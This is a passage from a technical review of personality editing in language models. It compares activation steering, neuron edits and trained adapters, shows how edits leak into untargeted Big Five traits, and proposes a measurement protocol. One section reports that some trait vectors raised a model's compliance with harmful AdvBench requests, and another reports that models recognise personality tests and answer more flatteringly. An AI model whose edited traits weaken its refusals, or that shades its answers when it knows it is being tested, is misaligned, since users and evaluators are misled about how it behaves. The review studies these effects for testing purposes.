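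| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction without any edit to the model. Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising that it is taking a personality test. From only five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once.

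The bias varied widely between models. With batches of ten questions instead of one, the average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the questions didn't remove the bias. Reverse-coding every item, so that agreement means less of the trait, cut GPT-4's average shift from 1.22 to 0.54. A tendency to agree therefore can't explain all of the effect.

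Subtracting the low edit's scores from the high edit's doesn't cancel a bias that differs between the two edits. Suppose a vector made a model give more socially desirable answers. It would lower the model's questionnaire score on neuroticism and raise its scores on the other four traits, whichever trait the researcher had named the vector after. One warning sign is a cross-trait table that changes with the number of questions in the prompt.

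A newer experiment shows how to limit the problem. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented personas. Each persona answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted scores on all five traits in the flattering direction for all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

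Okada and colleagues then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. Each pair contained two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model indicated which one described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well, though it collected half as many responses. The experiment tested deliberate faking by prompted personas, so it shows that the paired format reduces flattering answers, but not how much more flattering an edit would make a model's answers.

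If the tester scores paired questions by counting how often the model prefers each trait, the five scores always add up to the same total. A rise in the target trait then forces an equal combined fall in the other four, so the leakage ratio is at least 0.25 even for a perfectly selective edit. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model that estimates a separate strength for each trait from the pattern of preferences.

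### Little room on the scale

A trait that starts near one end of the scale can move far in only one direction. Bhandari and colleagues observe that steering has less effect on traits that start very high or very low. In the 2025 paper, unedited Llama scored 1.6 for neuroticism on a scale with a minimum of 1, so no edit could lower the score by more than 0.6.

The openness edit in the interference study nevertheless gave a neuroticism contrast of −3.00. If Llama started from the same neuroticism score in that study, at least 2.4 points of that contrast came from lowering openness. This is good evidence that a less open Llama sounds more anxious, but weak evidence that a more open one sounds calmer. By the same reasoning, lowering openness accounts for at least 1.9 points of the 2.70 contrast in agreeableness, which started at 4.2. These figures are rough because the starting scores come from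 each trait's own questions and the later contrasts probably don't.

If the unedited model already scores near the top or bottom of the scale, its score has little room to move further in that direction. The tester can check the unedited scores for this problem and avoid it by choosing questions on which the unedited model scores near the middle. A one-point change may also mean different things at different parts of the scale. Sunkavalli found that judges were relatively harsher on the better essays in two of four English essay sets, and relatively kinder to them in another.

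### When the questionnaire and the written answers disagree

Blas and colleagues' ranking of steering methods depended on whether they used multiple-choice items or written answers. Contreras found a wider gap between questionnaire answers and writing when comparing different models. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The models described themselves very consistently, but their self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of what the same models wrote.

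Guardedness is the clearest case of models' self-descriptions disagreeing with human ratings. The human ratings were most reliable for this trait, yet their correlation with the self-descriptions was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, though with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

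Checking the questionnaire against a judge model can also make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. For responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user), the questionnaire's scores correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was significant in a single test that didn't correct for the other traits, so the test needs repeating.

These correlations are across different models. An edit could still shift one model's questionnaire scores and its writing together, so the tester has to measure both. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a standard from psychology to check whether two inventories' scores for the same trait agree much more closely than their scores for different traits. Its threshold is a difference in correlation of more than .40. To assess an edit, the tester would apply the same comparison to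 the changes in scores. If an edit raises extraversion on the questionnaire but lowers it in written answers, neither result supports a general claim about extraversion.

### Broken text that resembles personality

A strong edit can damage a model's writing, and the damage can look like a sign of a trait. The essay answer about winging it, which Bhandari and colleagues printed in 2025, also contains the words "I don I don wanna do this anymore!" The broken phrase could reflect carelessness, distress, or just a failure to produce grammatical English.

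On Llama, pushing a trait in one direction damaged the text more than pushing it in the other, so contrasting the two directions can't cancel out the damage. Pushing any trait towards its undesirable end lowered fluency by 0.7 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale, while pushing towards the desirable end changed it by between −0.1 and +0.7. Ministral-8B was similar, losing 0.5 to 1.6 points in one direction and changing very little in the other. On such models, a judge that mistakes broken text for anxiety or carelessness will make other traits appear to move too, whichever trait is edited.

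The pattern did not hold for openness on Qwen-14B and the larger Ministral-24B, where raising the trait did more damage than lowering it. The judge that scored fluency may also have marked down unpleasant answers for their tone.

Benchmarks are a poor substitute for checking the text the model writes. At a steering strength of 4, Llama lost at most 2.2 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. But the test is multiple-choice, so a good score doesn't show that the model can still write a sound paragraph.

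A tester can delete words and repeat phrases in some of the unedited model's answers, then have the judge rate their traits. If the neuroticism ratings rise, the judge is scoring the damage as personality. It also helps to count repetitions and grammatical errors, recalculate the trait scores without the broken answers, and record the length of each answer. Contreras found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings, so a judge may react more strongly than a reader would to an edit that makes answers longer.

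### Few questions and no error bars

The variances in the 2025 paper from Bhandari and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the missing error bars. For openness on Llama, the variance was 0.20 when steered up and 0.96 when steered down. If these describe the spread across ten questions, the standard error of the contrast is

√((0.20 + 0.96) / 10) ≈ 0.34

The contrast was 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.9. The interval assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. It also relies on variances that can't all be right, because one is 1.30 for a trait whose average is 1.0, the bottom of the scale, where the answers could hardly vary at all.

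Two treatments in the Llama experiment produced practically the same vectors, which made one an accidental repeat of the other. Their results differed by only about 0.1 per cell, much less than 0.34, probably because both runs used the same questions. The repeat measures how much the results vary from run to run, but not how much they would vary with a different set of equally good questions.

With the same variances, asking 24 questions per trait would narrow the interval to about 0.4 points either way, and asking about 110 would narrow it to 0.2. Generating more answers to the same ten questions would help less.

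The tester can calculate a 95% interval with a bootstrap, which involves drawing questions at random with replacement, recalculating the contrasts and leakage ratios, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results. Each question's raised and lowered answers should be drawn together. With 20 off-target cells, about one interval will exclude zero by chance even if nothing moved, so a single small but significant cell is weak evidence that a trait moved.

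### What any edit would have done

Some of the change in the off-target traits may come from disturbing the model in any direction, so a cross-trait table has no obvious baseline. In the batch-size experiment from Salecha and colleagues, a change with no personality content moved all five traits. Another reason for caution is that the neuroticism edit on Ministral failed but still lowered extraversion. Even so, Bhandari and colleagues report no control edit.

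The leakage ratio especially needs a control because it averages absolute values, so random errors don't cancel. Suppose the off-target traits don't really move, and each contrast has a standard error of 0.34. The average absolute change will be about 0.27. With a target change of 3 points, that gives a leakage ratio of 0.09. With a target change of 1 point, it gives 0.27, which a reader could easily mistake for a real side effect.

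For activation steering, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the trait vector, added at the same layers. However, a random vector may barely affect the writing, so it may underestimate how much the trait vector changes scores just by disturbing the model. A second control is to shuffle the "high" and "low" labels on the training statements, compute the vector as usual and rescale it to the trait vector's length. For a weight edit, the equivalent control is an adapter of the same size, trained for just as long on neutral text. An off-target change counts as co-movement only if it is clearly larger than the changes these controls produce.

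### A minimum protocol

1. **Use separate questions for each trait.** Write at least 24 per trait, with neutral wording, and score each trait on the answers to its own questions. Scoring the same answers for the other four traits is a useful extra, because it shows how much the choice of questions matters.
2. **Judge each trait in a separate call.** Don't tell the judge which edit produced the answer, and have people rate a sample. Keep the judge's version fixed throughout. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000.
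3. **Add a second instrument.** If the main test uses written answers, add a questionnaire with one item per prompt, preferably with pairs of equally desirable statements. Report where the two disagree.
4. **Run a control edit.** Use a random or shuffled-label vector for steering, or a neutral adapter for a weight edit. Several controls are better than one, because a single random vector may be unusual.
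5. **Report both directions apart.** Give the unedited score, the raised score and the lowered score for every trait, along with fluency and length for each. Readers can calculate the contrast themselves.
6. **Give confidence intervals.** Resample the questions, and include an interval for the leakage ratio as well as for each cell.

With 24 questions per trait and one control run in both directions, this takes 13 rounds of 120 answers, or 1,560 in all. The main scores need one judge call per answer.

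## What activation steering moves besides its target

Blas and colleagues ran the broadest test of activation steering. They steered each of the five traits in 13 open models and scored all five each time. The target trait usually changed in proportion to the steering strength. The other traits changed less regularly, in a pattern that only partly resembled the human pattern. Other researchers claim cleaner control, but most infer it from the geometry of their vectors or report scores only for the target trait.

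### Ten strengths in 13 models

The models come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families and have about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The analysis excludes a fourteenth model, Gemma 3 1B, because only the edit raising agreeableness gave a valid result.

Blas and colleagues used their most effective vector, which is half the difference between the high-trait and low-trait averages. They call its length a centroid unit (a centroid is an average point) and use it to make strengths comparable across layers. Activations can differ greatly in size between layers, so a push that does nothing at one layer may ruin the text at another. They could usually find the best strength by counting up from one centroid unit, whereas in raw units it could be tens of thousands of steps away.

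The experiment had three stages:

1. For each trait, direction and layer, increase α by one unit at a time until the answers stop being fluent. The search stopped if average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, or if more than 5% of the answers fell below 90% of that level.
2. Choose the layer and strength that change the target trait most. Raising and lowering a trait each get their own layer and strength.
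3. Steer at ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the chosen one, and score all five traits at each.

The third stage gives 50 trends for each model, because each of the ten edits (five traits in two directions) is measured on all five traits. Ten of the trends are for the target trait and 40 are for an off-target trait.

The scores are for written answers to situational questions, with at least 24 questions per trait. Each trait apparently had its own questions, which is an advantage over the interference study by Bhandari and colleagues.

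The scoring is weaker. At this stage the scores apparently came from the classifiers used in the search for the best strength, not from GPT-5.1. Each classifier receives only the answer, not the question. In preliminary tests, the five classifiers distinguished high-trait from low-trait statements with 94.5% to 99% accuracy, but this doesn't show that each responds only to its own trait. If the conscientiousness classifier also gives agreeable statements high scores, the two scores will rise together even if only the model's agreeableness has changed. Running each classifier on the statements for the other four traits would test for this.

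### How regularly the traits moved

Blas and colleagues fitted a straight line to each trend. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

| Fit to a straight line | Target trends (130) | Off-target trends (520) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linear (R² of at least 0.95) | 48% | 13% |
| Mostly linear (at least 0.85) | 89% | 41% |
| Roughly linear (at least 0.75) | 96% | 56% |

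A developer who halves the steering strength can expect roughly half the change in the target trait, but can't assume that each side effect will also halve. The developer therefore needs to measure the side effects at the strength the product will use.

An off-target trend can fit a line badly because the trait jumps at some steering strength or levels off, which makes the side effect hard to predict. It can also fit badly because the trait barely moves, so most of the variation is noise. The percentages don't distinguish between these cases, so the 44% of off-target trends that weren't roughly linear could include both the worst side effects and the traits that steering barely changed.

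The edits were strong, about as strong as those in the interference study. Averaged over the 13 models, the best scores for raising and lowering each of the five traits differed by 3.1 to 3.2 points, on a scale where the maximum is 4. The smallest difference was 1.6 points, for extraversion in Gemma 3 4B.

Broken text probably explains little of the movement. Only 32 of about 1,300 combinations of model, edit and strength failed the fluency test, and in three-quarters of those a single answer caused the failure.

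### How closely the pattern matched the human one

Blas and colleagues looked for four patterns that follow from the two broader human factors, stability and plasticity.

| Human-like pattern | Models showing it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness move together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness move in opposite directions | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness move together | 4 |
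| Neuroticism and conscientiousness move in opposite directions | 1 |

No model showed all four. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B came closest, with three each.

The test is stricter than it appears from the counts. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, it uses four correlations, one for raising and one for lowering each trait, and all four must have the same sign as in humans. A model fails if both raising and lowering agreeableness make it more conscientious.

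If each of the four signs were an independent coin toss, a model would pass for a given pair one time in sixteen, so fewer than one of the 13 models would pass on average. But the signs probably tend to agree with each other. If they always agreed and only their shared direction were random, six or seven models would pass on average. The counts of ten and nine are above both figures. The count of four, for extraversion and openness, is between them, so it is weak evidence either way.

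The test is also more lenient than it looks, because it uses only trends that are roughly linear and ignores any correlations left undefined as a result. Just over half of the off-target trends qualified, so a typical pair had about two usable signs instead of four. For neuroticism and conscientiousness, the test gave no result for Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B.

Blas and colleagues suggest the mismatch may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. The best support for this is the result for neuroticism and conscientiousness, since only one model showed the pattern, which is among the strongest in people. One possible explanation is that worried people double-check things, and the study's definition of conscientiousness includes caution. An answer that begins "I would" and lists precautions could score high on both traits.

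The interference study found all four patterns in Llama-3-8B, perhaps partly because its judge seems to have rated the same answers for all five traits. The study also combined the raising and lowering edits into one contrast, which is an easier test to pass than requiring each direction to agree.

The patterns don't become more consistent as models grow, either. Among the Qwen3 models, the 4B showed three of them, the 8B showed only the one for neuroticism and agreeableness, and the 14B showed only the one for agreeableness and conscientiousness. A developer who moves to a larger model in the same family should redo the cross-trait table.

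### What λ measures

Blas and colleagues summarise leakage in one number for each model, λ. They start with the correlation between the target's score and an off-target trait's score across the ten strengths. For target i and off-target trait j, they average the correlation from raising i with the one from lowering it:

M(i, j) = (r from raising i + r from lowering i) / 2

λ is the average size of M, ignoring sign, over all pairs with a usable value. It was 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B.

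They describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target. That would be close to the leakage ratio, but a correlation can't measure it. A correlation shows how regularly two scores move together, not how far either one moves.

Suppose an edit to agreeableness takes its score steadily from 3.0 to 4.8 when raising the trait, and from 3.0 to 1.2 when lowering it. The other four traits in this invented example behave as follows:

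| Off-target trait | When agreeableness rises | When agreeableness falls | Contribution to λ | Contrast as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | rises steadily by 0.09 | falls steadily by 0.09 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | falls steadily by 1.8 | rises steadily by 1.8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | jumps by 1.0 at the first step, then stays there | drops by 1.0 at the first step, then stays there | left out (R² is 0.27) | 0.56 |
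| Openness | rises steadily by 1.0 | rises steadily by 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Extraversion and neuroticism count equally towards λ, although one changes twenty times as much as the other. The large jump in conscientiousness doesn't count because it isn't linear. Openness counts as zero because its two correlations, +1 and −1, cancel out. The high-minus-low contrast misses the change in openness for the same reason. For this edit, λ would be 0.67 and the leakage ratio 0.40.

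Including only roughly linear trends can also make steering look less precise than it is. An off-target trait that only fluctuates at random will usually fail the linearity test, so λ omits some of the cases where steering was most precise. In some models the test excludes many trends. Gemma 3 27B kept 22 of its 50. At most ten of those 22 can be target trends, and at least five must be, because only five target trends failed in the whole study. The model therefore kept between 12 and 17 of its 40 off-target trends.

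Blas and colleagues conclude that steering affected the target trait most strongly. λ doesn't establish this, because the target correlates perfectly with itself and no correlation can exceed 1. λ would be below 1 even if every off-target trait moved further than the target, as long as their movements were slightly irregular. The sizes of the changes would show which trait moved most, but the study plots the off-target changes without giving the numbers. If Blas and colleagues published the scores at the two ends of each trend, readers could calculate the leakage ratio directly.

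### Near-perpendicular directions in a 70B model

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* argues that a model may represent the traits separately. It reports nearly perpendicular directions for the traits in Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in the studies above.

The method starts with 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Elizabeth Bennet. Llama answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character and explained every answer. The experimenters put those explanations in a prompt, asked ten unrelated questions and recorded the activations. They then fitted a linear regression for each trait at each layer:

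trait score = w · a + b + error

a is the average activation for all characters with the same trait score, and w is the direction for the trait. The directions for different traits overlapped little. They also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, even though the regression had not used those adjectives.

The study scored no off-target trait, so it infers from the vectors that the traits are independent. Its main steering test covered only extraversion. The model chose five statements from a list of ten, half extraverted ("I make friends easily") and half introverted ("I have little to say"). Steering shifted the choices, but no statement on the list could reveal a change in agreeableness or neuroticism.

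The small overlaps between directions for different traits are weak evidence that the model keeps the traits apart. A ten-item scale with five options has at most 41 possible totals, so each regression had few distinct averages to fit. Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B contains 8,192 numbers, so many directions would fit those averages equally well. The trait directions aren't random, because those for the same trait resembled each other when derived from different parts of the text, but even two random directions would overlap very little in a space of that size.

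A direction that predicts a trait well may also be poor at changing it. Steering had little visible effect on the written answers. Blas and colleagues found something similar with vectors from logistic regression, a related way to find a separating direction. Each of their four vectors had the strongest effect in at most 2.1% of comparisons on written answers. A vector that barely changes the writing will also barely change the off-target traits, so a fair claim of selectivity requires a large change in the target.

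### Adding and subtracting trait vectors

*PERSONA* treats personality traits as vectors that can be combined arithmetically. It builds ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. For each vector, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it. Qwen2.5-7B, the model under study, answered the same questions under both kinds of instruction. The vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

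If the vectors are independent, adding two of them should produce both traits and subtracting one should remove its trait. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors did raise both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The reported results for these tests don't include the other three Big Five traits.

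The nervous and careless vectors point in partly similar directions. *PERSONA* attributes this to text in which anxious people are also inattentive, and argues that such overlaps have predictable effects and don't undermine vector arithmetic.

*PERSONA* also measured one off-target trait directly. The experimenters kept the outgoing vector at a strength of 1, varied the compassionate vector and had GPT-4.1-mini score both traits from 0 to 100. These are the results for the layer where steering worked best:

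| Strength of the compassionate vector | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

Between the two extremes, agreeableness rose by 13.1 points and extraversion by 1.9, or 15% as much. Extraversion could have risen further, since the outgoing vector raises it to 97.7 at twice the strength. This is the best published evidence here for selective steering. In the interference study, the same side effect was 67% of the target change on Llama and 80% on Ministral.

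Combining two of the paper's tables gives a second comparison. Without steering, Qwen scored 45.4 for extraversion and 90.8 for agreeableness. With only the outgoing vector at a strength of 1, extraversion rose by almost 40 points to 85.0, while agreeableness hardly moved, at 91.0. Agreeableness had little room to rise, but a fall would have been visible.

*PERSONA* goes too far in treating its experiment as proof that the traits are causally independent. The effect was small, but extraversion moved in the same direction as agreeableness in all 15 comparisons across five layers. The agreeableness edit was mild, and the outgoing vector, which was active throughout, may have held extraversion in place. The experiment also tested only one of the ten trait pairs and left out neuroticism, which moved a great deal in the interference study.

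The judge's reliability is better established for target traits than for side effects. Three human experts rated 200 steered answers, and their average ratings correlated at .91 with GPT-4.1-mini's. However, the comparison groups the answers by steered trait. It also covers steering strengths from −1 to 2, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. A judge could agree this closely with the experts and still misrate a slight change in an off-target trait.

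The two studies differ in model, vectors, questions and steering strength, so it isn't clear why the untargeted traits moved so much less in one than in the other. An obvious next step would be to measure how each of *PERSONA*'s vectors affects all five traits.

### Sliders trained one after another

According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steering several traits at once can make the text incoherent because each vector is derived from the unsteered model. Once the first vector changes the activations, the second is applied to activations unlike those it came from.

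The solution is to train the vectors one after another. For example, the experimenters first train a classifier to separate high-extraversion from low-extraversion text and use its weights as the first vector. They then train the agreeableness classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the first vector. The random shifts carry no information about agreeableness, so the second classifier learns to ignore them, and its vector has less in common with the first. Each later classifier is trained with shifts from all the earlier vectors.

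This procedure protects later vectors from earlier ones but leaves the first vector unchanged, so a developer who uses only that vector gets no benefit. The interference study also suggests that reducing the overlap between vectors does little to prevent side effects.

The paper's single-trait test steers Llama-3-8B on three traits and plots how each responds to its own slider, but it doesn't show whether the other traits changed. Another test moves several sliders at once and scores all five traits. It aims for high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, with openness and conscientiousness unchanged, and the paper reports that the model reached this profile with minimal interference.

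Two off-target traits were therefore measured, but only for one profile and with strengths chosen to suit it. Low agreeableness and high neuroticism tend to go together in people and in most of the models that Blas and colleagues steered, so the slider for each trait may also push the other in the intended direction, making the profile easier to reach. High extraversion is harder to combine with high neuroticism, so achieving both is more impressive.

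Matching a target profile across several traits also doesn't show that each slider leaves the other traits alone. The experimenters can use one slider to cancel another's side effect, so the final scores may look right even if no slider is selective. A table of scores with one slider active at a time would show whether each slider is selective. Longer answers would also help, since the model wrote at most 20 tokens per answer, about one sentence.

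### Editing neurons and sparse features

A steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once, so a more selective edit might change only a few. Each layer contains many units called neurons, which are active on some inputs but not others. NPTI, a method Deng and colleagues published in 2025, finds neurons whose activity is related to a trait and changes their activity as the model writes.

*PERSONA* compares its own vectors, NPTI and a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o rated how well each method produced the high end and the low end of each trait. The table shows the sum of the two ratings, so the maximum is 10.

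| Target trait | NPTI (neurons) | *PERSONA* (vectors) | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.81 | 9.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.26 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.45 | 9.86 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.69 | 9.87 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.79 | 9.42 |

Changing selected neurons can move a trait about as far as changing the whole activation, except for openness. But these scores cover only the target trait, so they don't show whether neuron edits have fewer side effects. The experimenters could find out without generating new text by having the judge rate the same answers for the other four traits, though questions written for those traits would be better.

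*PERSONA* suggests that the edit works less well on openness because the trait's parts, such as imagination and intellectual curiosity, are spread over more neurons than the method selects. If that is right, selecting more neurons would strengthen the edit but might also include some that affect other traits. A neuron that responds to enthusiasm, for example, could contribute to both openness and extraversion.

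Sparse autoencoders offer another way to make small edits. These networks re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher can steer with a feature that seems to represent one behaviour. There is reason for caution, because in Yap's experiment on AI agents, two almost perpendicular vectors built with a sparse autoencoder shared a side effect.

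### Layer, strength and direction

The choice of layer has a large effect on the target trait. Blas and colleagues found that steering generally worked best near the middle of the model when measured in written answers, but they found no such pattern with the multiple-choice questionnaire. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, the best layers for raising and lowering the trait were 14 and 13 in written answers, and 17 and 12 on the questionnaire. A developer who uses a questionnaire to choose the layer may therefore end up with a different edit than one who uses written answers.

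A trait can look impossible to change if the steering vector is added at the wrong layer. When *PERSONA* added its careless vector to Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 1, carelessness scored 15.6 out of 100 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. The vector would probably have few side effects at layer 15, but only because it has so little effect there overall.

How the choice of layer affects off-target traits is mostly unknown. In *PERSONA*'s experiment with the compassionate vector, extraversion moved between 14% and 15% as much as agreeableness at each of the five layers from 18 to 22. This suggests small changes of layer don't matter much, at least for this pair of traits. None of these studies compared side effects at distant layers with the target change held equal, which is the comparison a developer would need.

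Steering strength can also be a misleading guide to how far a trait will move. *PERSONA*'s nervous vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6 at a strength of 1, and to 96.8 at a strength of 2. Its dependable vector did nothing at either strength, because the unsteered model already scored 93.5. If a trait has no room to rise, any change caused by a strong edit to raise it will be in something else.

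Adding the vector less often also weakens the edit. Blas and colleagues got the strongest effect by adding it at every token and the next strongest by adding it at every second token. They compared these settings only on the target trait, so it isn't clear whether less frequent steering reduces side effects faster than it reduces the intended effect.

Some of the strongest edits combined a vector with a written description of the personality. This combination beat the vector alone on the target traits in 13 of 14 models, by 3.3% to 26.7%. Blas and colleagues don't report its effect on the other traits, but the descriptions are likely to move them too. The description for low openness says that the person dislikes being the centre of attention, which is a sign of introversion. The one for low conscientiousness begins with self-doubt, which is closer to neuroticism.

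The direction of an edit matters because raising and lowering a trait can have effects of different sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, Blas and colleagues raised conscientiousness by 1.3 points and lowered it by 2.3. *PERSONA* reports two ways to lower the same trait. Subtracting the dependable vector reduced dependability from 93.5 to 68.9, while adding the careless vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. The scales differ, but the careless vector clearly made the larger change. Because it also overlaps with the nervous vector, adding it may make the model more anxious than subtracting the dependable vector would.

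### Harmful requests

Steering a trait can also change behaviour that Big Five scores don't measure. *PERSONA* tested whether each vector made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts. The unsteered model complied with 25.3% of them.

| Trait | Compliance with the high end added | Compliance with the low end added |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 29.8% | 20.5% |
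| Conscientiousness | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Extraversion | 26.5% | 24.0% |
| Agreeableness | 24.1% | 25.9% |
| Neuroticism | 21.1% | 25.0% |

Openness had the largest effect on compliance. Making the model more inventive increased compliance by 4.5 percentage points, and making it more conventional reduced it by 4.8. Making the model more careless increased compliance by about 4 points, and making it more nervous reduced it by about the same amount. The dependable, calm, compassionate and self-interested vectors barely changed the traits they targeted at this strength and changed compliance by 1.2 points or less.

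These differences are modest. If the experimenters used all 520 prompts in AdvBench's usual set, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Chance is a less likely explanation for the openness results, because the two ends of that trait had opposite effects. A developer who wants a more imaginative assistant should therefore test its refusals as well as its other four traits.

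## What weight edits move besides their target

Training, unlike activation steering, lets a developer specify which traits should stay unchanged. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues did this in *Persona Cartography* (2026) for ten adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait. Every adapter moved its own trait most, but none left the other four unchanged. Some of the unwanted change seems to come from the training procedure itself and to be much the same whichever trait the adapter targets.

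### Training an adapter to change one trait

Baines and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the training on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They adapted Open Character Training, an existing procedure for giving a chatbot a lasting character. For each adapter it has four steps:

1. Write a constitution, a short first-person description of the character. It places the model at the high or low end of the target trait and adds that the model doesn't vary on the other four.
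2. Have a second model, the teacher, write a pair of answers to each of many everyday questions, such as "How do I stop missing deadlines at work?" One is the answer to prefer and the other is the answer to reject.
3. Train the adapter to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.
4. Have the model write reflections on its own character and hold conversations with itself, then continue training on that text.

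The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, the training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is an answer's probability under the model being trained and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so features they share have little effect on it.

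In an earlier version of the training, the teacher wrote the preferred answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, so the two answers differed in vocabulary, length and layout as well as in the trait. All ten adapters would learn some of the teacher's style from such pairs. Baines and colleagues report that having the teacher write both answers reduced the correlations between traits and helped amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite directions.

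The constitution can itself make other traits move with the target. Part of the one for low conscientiousness describes an assistant that is "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting". Self-doubt is closer to neuroticism, so the model can't follow this description fully without changing its neuroticism. The training questions have a similar problem. In one, the user has promised to help a friend move house and no longer feels like it. A reply that encourages the user to back out is both unreliable and unkind.

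An experiment by Baines and colleagues may show this in a model's writing. They also trained adapters for a model whose training text all predated 1930, with the constitution rewritten in period English. They asked it how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. With the conscientiousness suppressor at 1.5 times its trained strength, the answer included "Distraction irritates me, and I shrink from irritation," which is more irritable than careless. However, this is a single answer from a model that wrote less coherently than modern ones, and not all of its adapters worked.

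### What the ten adapters moved

Baines and colleagues measured the effects on Llama with a multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT and a judge model that scored written answers. They calibrated the judge against a human-validated panel, which is a stronger check than most steering studies made. They tested the other five models only on TRAIT and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so the evidence that the adapters work across model families shows little about how those models write.

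Requiring only that an edit move its target trait more than the others is a lenient test. An adapter meant to raise extraversion would pass if it raised that trait by 2 points and the other four by 1.9 each, a leakage ratio of 0.95. Some steering vectors still fail. When Bhandari and colleagues edited openness in an earlier Llama model, extraversion and neuroticism both moved slightly more than openness did.

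This comparison doesn't show that weight edits are more selective than steering. The adapters came from a procedure designed to keep the other traits constant, while the steering vectors came from simple averages, and the two studies used different questions and judges. A fairer test would compare the adapter with a steering vector built from the teacher's preferred and rejected answers, with both changing the target trait by the same amount.

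The published charts for Llama show each change as a percentage of the maximum possible change in that direction, so equal changes can look unequal. The judge's scale runs from −4 to 4, and unedited Llama scores about 2 on openness, so openness can rise by about 2 points but fall by about 6. A one-point rise therefore appears as about 50%, and a one-point fall as about 17%.

Suppose an extraversion amplifier raises extraversion from 0 to 3 and openness from 2 to 3, on a scale with a maximum of 4. Openness moved a third as many points as extraversion. Measured as a share of the room each trait had left to rise, openness moved 50% and extraversion 75%, which makes the openness shift two-thirds as large. Anyone comparing the result with other studies needs the change in points.

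Baines and colleagues suggest several reasons why the traits still move together. The teacher may associate the traits with each other when it writes the pairs, and the model may do the same when it reflects on itself. When they replaced GLM-4.5-Air with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, the adapters behaved in essentially the same way. The side effects are therefore unlikely to come from one teacher's quirks, although both teachers could have learned the same associations from human writing.

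### Combining a suppressor with an amplifier

A developer who wants a careless but outgoing character can add two adapters to the same weights:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW(conscientiousness suppressor) + s₂ΔW(extraversion amplifier)

If their effects on the scores also add up, the change in any trait B is

change in B = change from the suppressor alone + change from the amplifier alone

The corrections add exactly inside each weight matrix, but their effects are not guaranteed to add, because the model then passes the result through many nonlinear steps. The abstract of *Persona Cartography* describes the combined effects as approximately additive.

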